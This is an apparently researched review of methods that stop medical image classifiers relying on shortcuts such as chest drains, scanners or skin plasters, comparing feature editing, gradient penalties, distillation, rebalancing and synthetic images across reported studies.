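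The shortcut was tissue folds, which arise when a laboratory mounts a slice unevenly. The team labelled 2,000 patches, half of them with folds, and trained a linear classifier to detect folds using as few features as possible. It then turned each candidate feature up or down and used an image generator to show the result. Five features controlled the folds. Switching off only the two strongest removed the folds from more than 80% of 100 generated images.

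Kim and colleagues then trained a tumour classifier on data in which folds appeared with normal tissue, and tested it on data in which they appeared with tumours. The classifier found 99.0% of tumours in validation images with the original correlation but only 61.2% in the test set. Switching off the five features, without retraining, raised the test figure to 95.0%, the largest recovery on tissue slides in any of these studies. That figure doesn't include false alarms, so it doesn't show whether the edited classifier also flagged more healthy tissue.

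Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues used a simpler rule to choose features in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They computed how strongly each feature correlated with the presence of the shortcut, switched off the 1% with the highest correlation, and passed the reconstructed activation to the original readout. They tested this on skin images in which coloured plasters appeared beside half of the benign growths and 0.5% of the malignant ones. The worst group was therefore malignant growths with a plaster. The table compares the edit with retraining the last layer on the same labelled images.

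| Network | Labelled images per group | Worst-group accuracy, no edit | Last layer retrained | SAE features switched off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 25 | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% |
| ResNet50 | 200 | 33.5% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| AlexNet | 25 | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.8% |
| AlexNet | 200 | 38.6% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

With 25 images per group, the SAE edit did much better than retraining, probably because it needs labels only to rank features, while retraining needs them to fit a whole layer of weights. With 200 images per group, retraining nearly matched the edit on ResNet50 and beat it on AlexNet, an older network.

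The edit also worked when the labelled images were all benign, reaching 74.3% on ResNet50 with 25 images per group. This is useful because malignant growths with plasters are rare, and a developer may not have 25 of them.

*Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) introduces DIAL, a method intended to work without any labelled images. It applies to models that classify an image by comparing it with short text descriptions. The developer names the shortcut, and the model sorts the images by whether they seem to contain it. DIAL then selects the features that are more active in the images with the shortcut and whose directions resemble the activation of the shortcut's written name.

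DIAL then projects out the space spanned by these features instead of setting them to zero. On non-medical images, Yalavarthi and colleagues found that projection worked better, probably because it also removes related features that the search missed. They acknowledge that it can remove genuine features with similar directions too. To limit this, DIAL edits only images that look atypical for their predicted class.

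With BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and captions, DIAL raised worst-group accuracy on skin images from 42.2% to 68.4% and left average accuracy almost unchanged. On COVID-19 X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose only from 44.8% to 48.3%. Those percentages match 13 and 14 correct answers out of 29, so the gain may be a single image. The choice of SAE had a larger effect, since two other designs gave 20.7% and 34.5% on the same X-rays, both below the 44.8% without editing.

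### Scanner features in prostate tissue

Folds and plasters are objects that are either present or absent. EXPOSE tests whether an SAE can also isolate a scanner's signature, which covers the whole image.

Witte and colleagues used small, round tissue samples from men who had their prostates removed because of cancer. The task was to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. The team had images of the same 8,141 samples from both an Aperio scanner and a 3DHistech scanner, so differences in the tissue can't explain differences between the two sets of images.

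The edit had three steps:

1. A foundation model, H0-mini, turned each patch of a sample into 768 numbers. An SAE trained on images from both scanners rewrote them as 3,840 features, which the team averaged over the sample.
2. A linear classifier learned to tell the scanners apart from these features. The team ranked the features by their weights in this classifier, starting with those that pointed most strongly to the 3DHistech scanner.
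3. The team set the top-ranked features to zero and trained a new linear readout to predict relapse, using only the Aperio images.

The team also tried ranking features by how strongly they indicated the Aperio scanner, or either scanner. Removing the 3DHistech features gave the most consistent results on validation images, and removing the Aperio features brought no consistent benefit.

For the main test, the researchers used Aperio images from four sets of samples, each of which differed from the training samples in one respect. Three sets contained tissue that the laboratory had prepared differently, and the fourth contained tissue prepared in the standard way but taken from another part of the prostate. The table gives the AUROC for predicting relapse, averaged over five training runs.

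| Test images | Unedited activations | SAE, nothing removed | 256 features removed | 3,500 features removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another part of the prostate | 65.38% | 65.53% | 65.83% | 67.74% |
| Thin sections (1 µm instead of 2.5 µm) | 60.48% | 57.78% | 57.80% | 58.63% |
| Thick sections (10 µm) | 58.17% | 58.40% | 58.44% | 59.62% |
| Long staining (about ten times the usual time) | 61.67% | 61.79% | 62.04% | 62.67% |
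| Mean | 61.42% | 60.87% | 61.03% | 62.16% |

The SAE alone lowered the mean by about half a point, and removing 256 features recovered little of that. Only removing 3,500 features, which left 340, raised the mean above that of the unedited activations, by 0.74 points.

This mean gain is small compared with the spread across the four conditions, from a gain of 2.36 points to a loss of 1.85. Its standard error is about 0.9 points, so the result is compatible with no effect. The largest gain came from the samples with standard preparation, and the average gain on the three sets that changed the preparation was 0.2 points.

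On thin sections, the edited model performed worse than the unedited one no matter how many features the team removed. Most of the loss came from the SAE, which was trained only on sections of standard thickness and lowered performance by 2.7 points before any features were removed. Removing 3,500 features recovered less than one point. The features that distinguish two scanners evidently don't capture everything that changes when tissue is cut differently.

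Choosing how many features to remove is also difficult. Removing 256 worked best on validation images from the two scanners. A developer without relapse data from the four other conditions would have had no reason to choose 3,500, and removing 256 gave a lower mean than making no edit.

It is also unclear why removing so many features helped. Witte and colleagues compared their ranking with random removal only on an index of how strongly the features reflect relapse rather than the scanner. Removing the ranked features raised that index, while removing up to about 1,000 random ones barely changed it. They did not make this comparison for relapse prediction, where a readout with 340 inputs may overfit less than one with 3,840. The choice of features seems to matter somewhat. When the team instead removed the 3,500 features that pointed most strongly to the Aperio scanner, the AUROC on Aperio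 validation images was 69.7%, compared with 71.4%.

The experiment also doesn't directly test shortcut removal, because all the images used to train the relapse readout came from one scanner, so the scanner could not help predict relapse during training. Without any edit, the readout did about as well on images from the unfamiliar 3DHistech scanner (68.6%) as on those from the Aperio scanner (68.2%). The foundation model encoded the scanner, but this did not measurably harm the readout's performance. A better test would use training data in which most relapses came from one scanner and test data in which the pattern was reversed.

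### Turning image regions down and up

Achara, Manickam and colleagues at King's College London (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, edit activations by their location in the image. They start with a network deliberately trained on biased data and compare it with two others of the same design. The first, a balanced network, learned the same diagnosis from data in which the shortcut predicted the diagnosis weakly or not at all. The second, a shortcut network, learned to predict the shortcut itself, such as the patient's sex.

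For each image, the team computes an attribution heatmap for every network and ranks the regions in each. Shortcut regions are those that make the biased network's ranking resemble the shortcut network's, after subtracting what the balanced network's ranking can explain. Disease regions are defined the same way, with the shortcut and balanced networks swapped. On chest X-rays, the shortcut regions for sex were mostly around the breast shadow and below the lungs, and the disease regions were in the lungs.

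After removing the overlap between the two maps, the method gives every location a shortcut score *S* and a disease score *T*, both between 0 and 1. It multiplies the activation at that location by

(1 − *S*)(1 + *T*)

The value at a location with *S* = 1 drops to zero whatever its disease score. If *S* = 0 and *T* = 1, the value doubles, and if both are 0.5, it shrinks to 0.75 of the original. The researchers apply these factors in all twelve layers of a vision transformer, or in the last two stages of a ResNet50. They can use each image's own maps or maps averaged over groups of images with similar patterns.

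Achara and colleagues tested the edit on three medical datasets. In the biased CheXpert training data, 90% of the X-rays with fluid around the lungs came from women and 90% of those without it came from men. Melanoma was correlated with the collection an image came from in the skin images (ISIC2019), and cancer was correlated with the medical centre in the lymph node images (Camelyon17). The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst groups on balanced test sets. These results use the group maps.

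| Images and shortcut | Network | Gap without edit | Gap after edit | Gap in the balanced network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays, sex | Vision transformer | 36.9 | 24.1 | 10 |
| | ResNet50 | 41.4 | 41.3 | 12 |
| Skin, image collection | Vision transformer | 38.2 | 30.8 | 14 |
| | ResNet50 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 11 |
| Lymph nodes, medical centre | Vision transformer | 31.6 | 28.5 | 11 |
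| | ResNet50 | 39.8 | 36.3 | 28 |

Average accuracy rose slightly in all six cases, so the edit did not narrow the gap merely by making the best group worse. But the gains varied between the four networks the team trained for each case. The 12.8-point improvement on chest X-rays had a standard deviation of 7.6 points. For ResNet50 on the same X-rays, the group maps did not narrow the gap, while each image's own maps narrowed it by 5.2 points.

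The location of the edit matters. When Achara and colleagues shuffled the shortcut scores across the image, so that the edit suppressed random regions, the gap on the medical images never narrowed by more than 0.1 points. Suppressing the shortcut regions without amplifying the disease regions was unreliable for skin and lymph node images. They expected this because colour, resolution and staining affect the whole image, so there is no separate region to suppress.

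Recomputing the maps and repeating the suppression gave mixed results in the vision transformer. After five rounds, the gap on chest X-rays had narrowed by 20.3 points, compared with 12.8 without repetition, while average accuracy had fallen by 0.4 points. The gap on lymph node images had narrowed by 6.6 points instead of 3.1, but the gap on skin images had narrowed by only 6.5 points instead of 7.4.

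The balanced network still had a smaller gap than any of these edited networks, and the method can't work without it. A developer with enough balanced data to train that network could use it instead of editing the biased one. The maps may therefore be more useful for finding where an existing model picks up a shortcut than for correcting it.

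## Retraining a model to ignore a shortcut it still encodes

Projection and feature editing change the activations that reach the readout. A developer can instead leave the activations unchanged and retrain the readout until the shortcut, which the model still encodes, no longer affects the score.

### The sensitivity penalty

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the task loss, a number that measures how far the model's scores are from the labels. The penalty adds a second term:

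total loss = task loss + *λ* × average of (∇*s*(*z*) · *v*)²

Here *s*(*z*) is the readout's score for the activation *z*, and *v* is the shortcut direction, scaled to length 1. The gradient ∇*s*(*z*) lists how fast the score changes with each number in the activation. Its dot product with *v* is the sensitivity, which is how fast the score changes as the activation moves along the shortcut direction. Squaring the sensitivity makes positive and negative values count equally, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty relative to the labels.

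If the readout is a single layer with weights *w*, the gradient is *w* for every image and the penalty is (*w* · *v*)². Suppose *w* = (1, 0.9), where the first number is the weight on the lung edge and the second is the weight on the drain, so that *v* = (0, 1). Then *w* · *v* = 0.9 and the penalty is 0.81. The slope of this penalty with respect to the weights is 2*λ*(*w* · *v*)*v*, which is (0, 1.8) for *λ* = 1. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, so the penalty shrinks only the drain's weight. With a step size of 0.1, that weight drops from 0.9 to 0.72 after one step and to 0.576 after two.

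The task loss determines the other weight. Suppose every training patient with a pneumothorax has a drain and nobody else does. The two numbers are then equal in every training image, so the task loss depends only on the sum of the weights. Weights of (1, 0.9), (0, 1.9) and (1.9, 0) each sum to 1.9 and fit the labels equally well, but only the last has a penalty of zero, so training ends there.

If the readout's constant is −1.2, an untreated patient with a collapsed lung, whose features are (1, 0), scores −0.2 before retraining and 0.7 after, so the retrained detector finds the disease. Projecting out the drain without retraining would leave the weights at (1, 0), and every patient with a collapsed lung would score −0.2.

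With real data, a model can rarely swap the drain for the lung edge this cleanly. If the edge is visible in only some of the collapsed lungs, the drain helps the model fit labels that it can't fit from the edge, so training leaves some weight on the drain unless *λ* is large.

### RR-ClArC

*From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) introduced this penalty as Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC). An older method, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), penalises sensitivity to pixels in a region someone has marked as irrelevant. RRR can't handle a cue that covers the whole image, because the marked region would then include the disease.

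RR-ClArC estimates the shortcut direction at one layer and trains only the later layers with the penalty. It keeps the encoder frozen for the same reason that retraining after projection does. For VGG16, the penalty lengthened training by about 20%, compared with 73% for RRR.

The team tested the method on two medical datasets, adding an artificial shortcut to images of one class in each. In hand X-rays used to estimate a child's age, the shortcut was extra brightness. In skin images, it was a text message written into the least significant digits of the pixel values, where people can hardly see it. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on clean test images, then on test images that all contain the shortcut.

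| Images | Network | Ordinary training | Projection (P-ClArC) | Gradient penalty (RR-ClArC) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand X-rays | VGG16 | 78.8% / 49.8% | 78.9% / 77.4% | 78.8% / 77.7% |
| | ResNet-18 | 75.1% / 46.3% | 75.0% / 70.7% | 71.1% / 74.2% |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2% / 44.3% | 65.2% / 35.1% | 77.6% / 70.3% |
| Skin | VGG16 | 76.2% / 34.9% | 75.1% / 49.0% | 74.3% / 57.0% |
| | ResNet-18 | 81.8% / 56.8% | 60.8% / 59.9% | 78.5% / 71.2% |
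| | EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2% / 62.9% | 19.7% / 29.6% | 78.7% / 75.6% |

On images with the shortcut, the penalty did best in all six cases. It also avoided the collapse that projection caused in EfficientNet-B0, probably because the later layers could adapt during retraining, while projection gave them activations they had never processed. Dreyer and colleagues write that the penalty did not significantly hurt accuracy on clean images, but EfficientNet-B0 lost 5.5 points on skin images and ResNet-18 lost 4 on hand X-rays. These losses are probably a side effect of the penalty.

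The penalty can also apply to one diagnosis at a time, which plain projection can't do. Dreyer and colleagues tested this on everyday photographs in which a timestamp was a shortcut for one kind of fish. Projection lowered accuracy on related classes such as digital clocks, while penalizing only the fish score did not.

If a shortcut raises one score by 3 and lowers another by 3, their sum doesn't change, so a penalty on the sum would miss both effects. RR-ClArC therefore gives each score a random plus or minus sign for every image before adding them. On average, the square of the total change then equals the sum of the squared changes in each score, here 9 + 9 = 18.

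### The direction matters more than the form of the penalty

Like projection, the penalty can leave the shortcut in place if the direction is inexact. In the six X-rays used earlier to compare estimates, a drain raised only the first number of the activation, but the best drain detector had weights proportional to (1, −1). A penalty along (1, −1) is zero when the readout's two weights are equal, yet a readout with equal, nonzero weights still responds to the drain. A penalty along the true direction, (1, 0), pushes the first weight to zero.

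Fel and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, compared directions for the penalty on the version of Waterbirds that they also used to test LEACE. With a frozen encoder, one form of the penalty gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90% along the difference of means and about 80% along a linear classifier's direction. The direction that best separated the two backgrounds by a least-squares measure gave the lowest accuracy, 61% to 63%. Activations probably varied little along that direction, so the penalty constrained values that the readout barely used.

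They also compared seven forms of the penalty. A penalty can use the slope itself or the change in the score after changing the activation's coordinate along *v*. The change can set the coordinate to zero (deletion), replace it with another image's coordinate (shuffling), or add a random amount to it (noise). The "gradient × input" form multiplies the slope by the coordinate.

For a single-layer readout, every form equals (*w* · *v*)² times a positive constant. In the example with a drain weight of 0.9, suppose half the training images have a drain. Deletion changes the score by 0.9 in those images and doesn't change it in the others, so the average squared change is 0.405, half the 0.81 that the plain gradient gives. Doubling *λ* for the deletion form makes the two equal.

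When the readout has several layers, the forms can give different results. For example, a score might rise steeply as a drain appears and then level off, so the slope is nearly zero at both ends even though the drain has a large effect. Deletion and shuffling capture that effect, but the plain gradient misses it. In practice, the difference was small while the encoder stayed frozen. All seven forms exceeded 95% worst-group accuracy on the bird images with a single-layer readout and 94% with three layers.

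Choosing *λ* is harder than choosing the form. In Dreyer and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on images with the shortcut rose with *λ* up to a turning point and then fell. Finding that point requires validation images in which the shortcut appears without the disease, or the disease without the shortcut. Delzer and Bender re-tested RR-ClArC with little data and very strong shortcuts, and found that they had too few of these images to choose settings reliably. Methods based on explanations of the model, including RR-ClArC, still generally did better than the conventional corrections in their comparison. The most consistent was another explanation-based method, which adds altered copies of images to the training data.

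### Correcting a chest drain shortcut

Fel and colleagues applied the penalties to the same CheXpert chest X-rays used with LEACE. Of the 1,152 training images, one per patient, 576 showed both a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) and a drain and 576 showed neither, so the labels fit the task of finding drains as well as the task of finding collapsed lungs. An automatic detector labeled the drains.

The encoder was RAD-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays, and its weights stayed frozen. The team averaged its activations for many small patches of the image into a single list of 768 numbers, which a single-layer readout turned into a prediction. The validation and test sets each contained 100 patients, 25 for every combination of pneumothorax and drain (present or absent).

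The reference points for worst-group accuracy are again 33.3% after ordinary training and 56.0% after training on balanced data. With a single drain direction computed from the labels, all the penalties closed most of that gap. With subspaces of several directions, built without drain labels, several penalties matched or exceeded the balanced readout, including the plain gradient and gradient × input. Each group had only 25 patients, so the improvements over the balanced readout deserve little weight.

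More importantly, 56% is barely better than tossing a coin, which would classify about half of each group correctly, and no hospital could use such a detector. The penalty can stop a readout from using the drain, but it can't supply a clear signal of the collapsed lung. That signal may be weak because the model averages over patches, and a faint line at the edge of the lung occupies only a few of them. The small training set may also have contributed.

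Projection, LEACE and the other erasure method in the comparison did about as well as the penalties on these X-rays. This is expected mathematically, because projecting out *v* and retraining a single-layer readout finds the best weights that give the shortcut direction no influence, and a large penalty leads to the same weights. The two approaches also had similar accuracy on the bird images, as long as the encoder was frozen.

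Erasure changed the activations enough to reduce the original background detector to near guessing, while the penalties left it as accurate as before. A hospital that uses one encoder for several tasks might therefore prefer the penalty, although it could also apply erasure only to the input of the pneumothorax readout. For a frozen encoder and a single-layer readout, the choice between the two methods is mostly a matter of convenience.

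### Finding the shortcut with a language model

The drain direction above required someone, or some detector, to label drains. Fel and colleagues also tested whether a language model could pick out the shortcut from the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The procedure had five steps:

1. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's activations, with 64 features active at a time.
2. They kept the 120 features that best separated training images with and without a pneumothorax. Both signs of disease and shortcuts can meet this criterion.
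3. For each feature, they showed the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the five training X-rays that activated it most, with the active areas highlighted. The model described the highlighted structure and scored it from 0 to 10.
4. They kept the features with a score of at least 8 and used them to rank 600 other X-rays. An image's rank depended on how strongly the features responded at their peak, compared with their usual values.
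5. Among patients with the same diagnosis, they treated the top 40% as containing the shortcut and the bottom 40% as free of it, and discarded the rest. Pairing the two groups gave 240 pairs of images, and the average difference between their activations was the shortcut direction.

The team tried two sets of instructions for the language model. In the first, they said that every training patient with a pneumothorax had a drain, and asked whether the highlighted structure was a tube or line. This yielded 24 features. In the second, they didn't mention drains and asked only for cues that are not themselves evidence of a pneumothorax. This yielded 38 features, including 18 of the first 24.

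Some of the additional features marked ECG leads, the image border and printed text such as "portable". The two sets led to similar worst-group accuracy, so there was no need to tell the language model which shortcut to look for. This is an advantage over the toolkit of Cajas and colleagues, which can check only for cues someone has already labelled.

The procedure still depended on drain labels in two places. The team used them to select the 600 X-rays, which came in equal numbers from the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. Without that selection, the method could have failed. In the training set, for instance, every patient with a pneumothorax has a drain, so the top and bottom 40% would all have drains, and the difference between them would reflect something other than drains. The team also needed drain labels for the 100 validation patients, because it chose *λ* and the other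 settings by worst-group accuracy on that set.

A developer with no drain labels would therefore have a harder task than the experiment suggests. A radiologist should also check the selected features. If the language model mislabeled a lung-edge feature as a tube feature, the penalty would suppress evidence the detector needs. The radiologist would also have to decide whether to suppress cues with some medical meaning, such as the word "portable".

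### Why eight directions worked better than one

An eight-dimensional subspace gave better results than a single direction. The team started with the average difference between the pairs and added the seven directions, all at right angles to the average, along which the individual differences varied most. The penalty applied to the readout's sensitivity along all eight directions.

Penalising a single direction may not be enough to stop the model from using drains as a shortcut. Suppose a drain on the left shifts the activation by (1, 1) and one on the right shifts it by (1, −1). If both sides are equally common in the images used to estimate the direction, the average shift is (1, 0), and a penalty along it doesn't limit the readout's use of the second number. If drains in the training set are mostly on the left, the readout can still use that number to detect many of them. Penalising both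 directions prevents this.

Fel and colleagues suggest two explanations for why eight directions beat one. Drains differ in their course and position, and there are several cues, such as drains and image borders. Errors by the language model can't be the whole reason, because eight directions also beat one when the pairs came from drain labels.

About 98% of the labelled drain direction's length lay inside the subspaces built with the language model, whereas a random eight-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional space would typically contain about 10%. The subspaces therefore included the drain, but they may also have included ordinary variation between patients, because the images in a pair also differed in body size, positioning and everything else that varies from patient to patient. Penalising any of the seven additional directions that represent such variation could help a readout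 with so little training data just by leaving it fewer numbers to overfit, but could also remove diagnostic information.

### When the encoder trains too

All the X-ray results above come from a frozen encoder. If a developer also trains the encoder, the shortcut can move to a different direction. Suppose an activation has three numbers, where the second represents the drain and the third is unused. A penalty along (0, 1, 0) pushes the drain's weight in the readout to zero. Further training can then change the encoder so that the drain raises the third number instead. With readout weights of (1, 0, 0.9), the penalty is still zero, but the prediction depends on the drain as much as before.

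Fel and colleagues observed this in DINOv2 on the bird images. When they kept penalizing the original background direction, worst-group accuracy rose at first, while the actual background direction turned away from the penalized one. To correct for this, they recomputed the direction every 100 training steps from the encoder's current activations, using 64 birds, each pictured on both backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy at the last layer then reached 93% to 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty, compared with 51.6% after ordinary training.

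Updates have to be frequent enough to keep up with the shortcut as it moves. How fast it moves depends on the learning rate and on how much using the background would still reduce the model's errors. Updating every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and kept it there. With updates every 500 or 5,000 steps, the readout's use of the background could increase again between updates, and accuracy took longer to improve.

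Re-estimating the directions doesn't require new labels, because the same images can be run through the changed encoder. But X-rays of one patient that differ only in whether a drain is present are much harder to obtain than images of birds pasted onto two backgrounds, so the updated directions would probably be less exact for X-rays.

Even when the penalty follows the shortcut, training can satisfy it either by making the readout stop using the background or by making the encoder stop representing it. The gradient × input form allows both, because it multiplies the readout's slope by the activation's coordinate, and either factor can go to zero. With this form, the activations for the same kind of bird on land and on water merged, whereas with the plain gradient they stayed apart and the original detector could still identify the background almost perfectly.

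Whether the shortcut stays readable matters if a developer wants to keep checking which images contain it, or if another readout needs it. The forms of retraining that gave the highest accuracy at the last layer were the ones that made the background unreadable to the original detector. A developer can prevent this by blocking the part of the training signal that would shrink the shortcut's coordinate.

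Every form of the penalty at layer 9 left the background readable, with an AUROC of 98% to 100%, and worst-group accuracy ranged from 85.9% to 93.8%. The erasure methods did worse at that layer, probably because they leave nonlinear traces.

These figures aren't a reliable guide to results on X-rays, because a bird is a large, distinct object that DINOv2 represents well, whereas the chest X-ray readout performed poorly on the lung even with balanced data. Freezing the encoder is safer for a developer who has a reasonable direction but no way to track it.

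### Matching a teacher trained on clean data

The penalty needs a direction, which is not known for some cues. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) instead use knowledge distillation, which trains one network to imitate another. They fine-tune a teacher network on a small, hand-picked set of images in which the shortcut does not predict the disease. A student network then learns from the full, biased dataset while also matching the teacher's predictions.

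Most distillation compares only the final predictions. Boland and colleagues also attach small readouts to the intermediate layers of both networks, so that each layer yields its own estimate of the probability of disease. For every image, the student's loss combines its error on the label with its disagreement with the teacher at these layers and at the output. The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in its usual form is

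*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* the student's. Suppose an X-ray shows a drain and a faint lung edge, and at some layer the teacher's probability of pneumothorax is 60% while the student's is already 95%. The divergence is 0.56. If the student's probability falls to 70%, the divergence drops to 0.02. The loss thus discourages the student from becoming confident earlier, or more strongly, than the visible disease justifies.

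The team chose intermediate layers because its earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts had shown effects on confidence there. A correction only at the output may come after the network has built its internal features around the cue. In these experiments, distillation at intermediate layers reduced shortcut learning significantly more than distillation at the last layer.

The team tested the method on chest X-rays from CheXpert, skin images from ISIC 2017 and synthetic brain MRI scans with subtle structural shortcuts. It outperformed ordinary training, augmentation (training with randomly altered images) and corrections that use group labels. In many cases, the student performed about as well as a network trained on data without the shortcut, including on images from other sources. The team also tested training data with several shortcuts at once.

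A teacher fine-tuned on clean medical images worked better than one trained only on everyday photographs, and better than a general penalty on confidence at the intermediate layers. The teacher could also be smaller than the student, as when AlexNet guided ResNet-18. This makes the method practical when there is little clean data, because a small teacher can learn from a dataset that a large network would overfit.

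With distillation, the developer doesn't have to label the shortcut in every training image or estimate its direction. But if an unnoticed shortcut also predicts the disease in the clean set, the teacher can learn it and the student will copy it. The student also needs a full training run on the original data, which a hospital that has bought a finished model usually can't provide.

For chest drains, the clean set would have to include enough X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs. In the hypothetical hospital, only 20 of the 1,000 images show one. A teacher trained on so few would learn poorly what a collapsed lung looks like without a drain, so training the student to match it more closely would not help.

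## Correcting the training data, and how the results compare

A developer who still has the training images can change them, or change how much each one counts in training, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the disease. Most ways of doing this depend on counterexamples, which are images that show only the disease or only the shortcut. When the shortcut is a chest drain, these are X-rays of a collapsed lung without a drain and of a healthy or re-expanded lung with one.

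### Rebalancing

Rebalancing makes every combination of disease and shortcut count equally. The invented hospital has 180 training X-rays with a pneumothorax and a drain, 20 with only a pneumothorax, 10 with only a drain and 790 with neither. Multiplying the errors in these groups by about 1.4, 12.5, 25 and 0.3 respectively makes each group count as much as 250 images. The developer can instead oversample, drawing images from the three smaller groups repeatedly until each supplies 790, which has much the same effect.

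This changes the model's starting odds for each patient. With the original data, a faint lung line that multiplied the odds by 20 raised the probability for a patient without a drain to only about one third. In the rebalanced data, the odds start even with or without a drain, so the same line raises them to 20 to 1, or a probability of 95%.

That is too high for most hospitals, because half of the rebalanced images show a pneumothorax. In an emergency department where one patient in ten has a pneumothorax, the developer has to multiply the odds by 1/9, which gives the correct figure of 69%. Without rebalancing, patients with a drain would have needed a different factor from patients without one.

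Rebalancing requires both labels for every training image. It also repeats the images in small groups without adding new ones, so a large network can memorise the ten X-rays with only a drain.

Rebalancing fails completely when there are no counterexamples, as in the training X-rays of Fel and colleagues' drain experiment, because an empty group contributes nothing whatever its weight. A model that reports a pneumothorax whenever there is a drain makes no errors in either of the remaining groups, so nothing in the data favours relying on the lung over the drain.

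### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks, adjusts group weights during training to reduce the worst group's loss. The groups start with equal weights. At each step, the method multiplies a group's weight by exp(*η* × the group's loss), where *η* sets how fast the weights change, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. If two groups have losses of 0.1 and 1 and *η* is 1, their weights go from 0.5 each to 0.29 and 0.71. A group therefore gains weight when the network does badly on it, whereas rebalancing depends only on group size.

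Memorisation is a problem here too, since a memorised group has a low training loss even if the network fails on new images from that group. Delzer and Bender describe two remedies from the original work. One is to keep the network's weights small and stop training early. The other is to add *C*/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* images, which steers the method towards small groups. With *C* = 1, a group of ten images gets an extra 0.32 and a group of 790 gets 0.04.

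Group DRO requires shortcut labels for all training and validation images, but Just Train Twice doesn't need them for the training images. It first trains a weaker model, then gives extra weight to the images that model got wrong. If the errors were like those in the invented test table, 22 images would get extra weight, 17 of them counterexamples.

Both methods did worse than distillation in the comparison by Boland and colleagues. But the team used the settings recommended by the methods' inventors without tuning them for the medical images, so the results may understate how well the methods can do.

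### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining leaves the encoder unchanged and needs only a small set of images, with the same number from each group. Kirichenko and colleagues used a set a quarter the size of the original training data, and they recommend using images the network was not trained on.

This takes minutes, but the smallest group limits the size of the set. The invented hospital would have only 40 images to fit the 1,024 weights of a DenseNet-121's last layer. These images would also come from the network's training data, so the network may already classify them correctly and have nothing left to learn from them.

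### Removing the cue, or adding hospitals

Masking the cue or cropping it out doesn't require counterexamples, but a person or program has to find the cue, or the organ to crop to, in every image, including those of future patients. Masking can also create a new shortcut. If a grey box covers every drain and appears nowhere else, the box predicts pneumothorax as well as the drain did, so the developer has to place similar boxes on X-rays without drains.

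Collecting images from more hospitals helps if the disease is about equally common in the images from each. Otherwise the hospital becomes a shortcut, as in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia data. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) warn that merging data from many hospitals can create such correlations between hospital and disease even in very large collections. They cite DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 work as evidence that a smaller dataset, selected to avoid the correlation, can give better results at other hospitals.

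### Making the missing images

If counterexamples are rare, a developer can try to generate them. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) used diffusion models, which build images step by step from noise, to add training images of underrepresented conditions and patient groups.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that edits an existing chest X-ray to match a short text description, such as "right pleural effusion". It combines RoentGen, a chest X-ray generator, with a public image-editing method, and needs no further training. The tool targets the use of other diseases as shortcuts. Very ill patients often have several findings at once, so a network can learn to raise all its scores whenever an X-ray looks abnormal.

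A radiologist and a radiology resident examined 800 edited X-rays, 400 each. They judged 93% realistic. For six conditions, they found the requested condition in 89% to 99% of the X-rays, but the rate was 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, so the team dropped those two. The readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, which may have made the edited ones seem more realistic.

The team then added one condition at a time to normal X-rays and ran the edited images through four existing models. In every model, the scores for other conditions rose too. In Ark+, the foundation model that was least affected, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Part of this rise may be justified, because the edits often added an enlarged heart that the team had not asked for. It appeared in 92% of the images meant to show only fluid in the lungs, and in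 35% to 50% of those meant to show other conditions.

To correct the problem, the team trained a network on X-rays from 20,000 real patients in the NIH collection and 136,000 synthetic images. The labels for the synthetic images accounted for the unwanted additions. For example, an image edited to show fluid in the lungs got a label of about 0.92 for an enlarged heart instead of 0 or 1. The table shows the AUROC of the new network and of an existing one trained only on real NIH images.

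| Finding | NIH | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest (Spain) | CheXpert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enlarged heart | 93% → 96% | 76% → 81% | 89% → 91% | 74% → 81% |
| Fluid in the lungs | 77% → 96% | 69% → 77% | 78% → 81% | 72% → 77% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 89% → 94% | 82% → 88% | 84% → 85% | 83% → 86% |
| Pneumonia | 74% → 80% | 53% → 55% | 67% → 69% | 54% → 57% |
| Hernia | 88% → 99% | 68% → 89% | 80% → 91% | Not tested |
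| Lung mass | 83% → 89% | 63% → 61% | 86% → 85% | 58% → 59% |

The new network did better in all but two comparisons, though removing shortcuts may not be the only reason. The existing network came from another group, so the two differ in more than the synthetic images. The largest gains on NIH images were also for the two rarest findings, fluid in the lungs and hernia, which each appear in fewer than 300 of the 64,628 NIH X-rays used. Thousands of synthetic examples would help with these even if the network had no shortcuts. On the Spanish images, Ark+, which had learned from six real datasets, still did better than the new network on five of the six findings.

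When the team repeated its test on the new network, adding one condition usually no longer raised the scores for others. But the network now tended to underrate a second condition when one was already present. Each synthetic image had been edited to show a single condition, so the network had learned the opposite shortcut, treating one finding as evidence against the rest.

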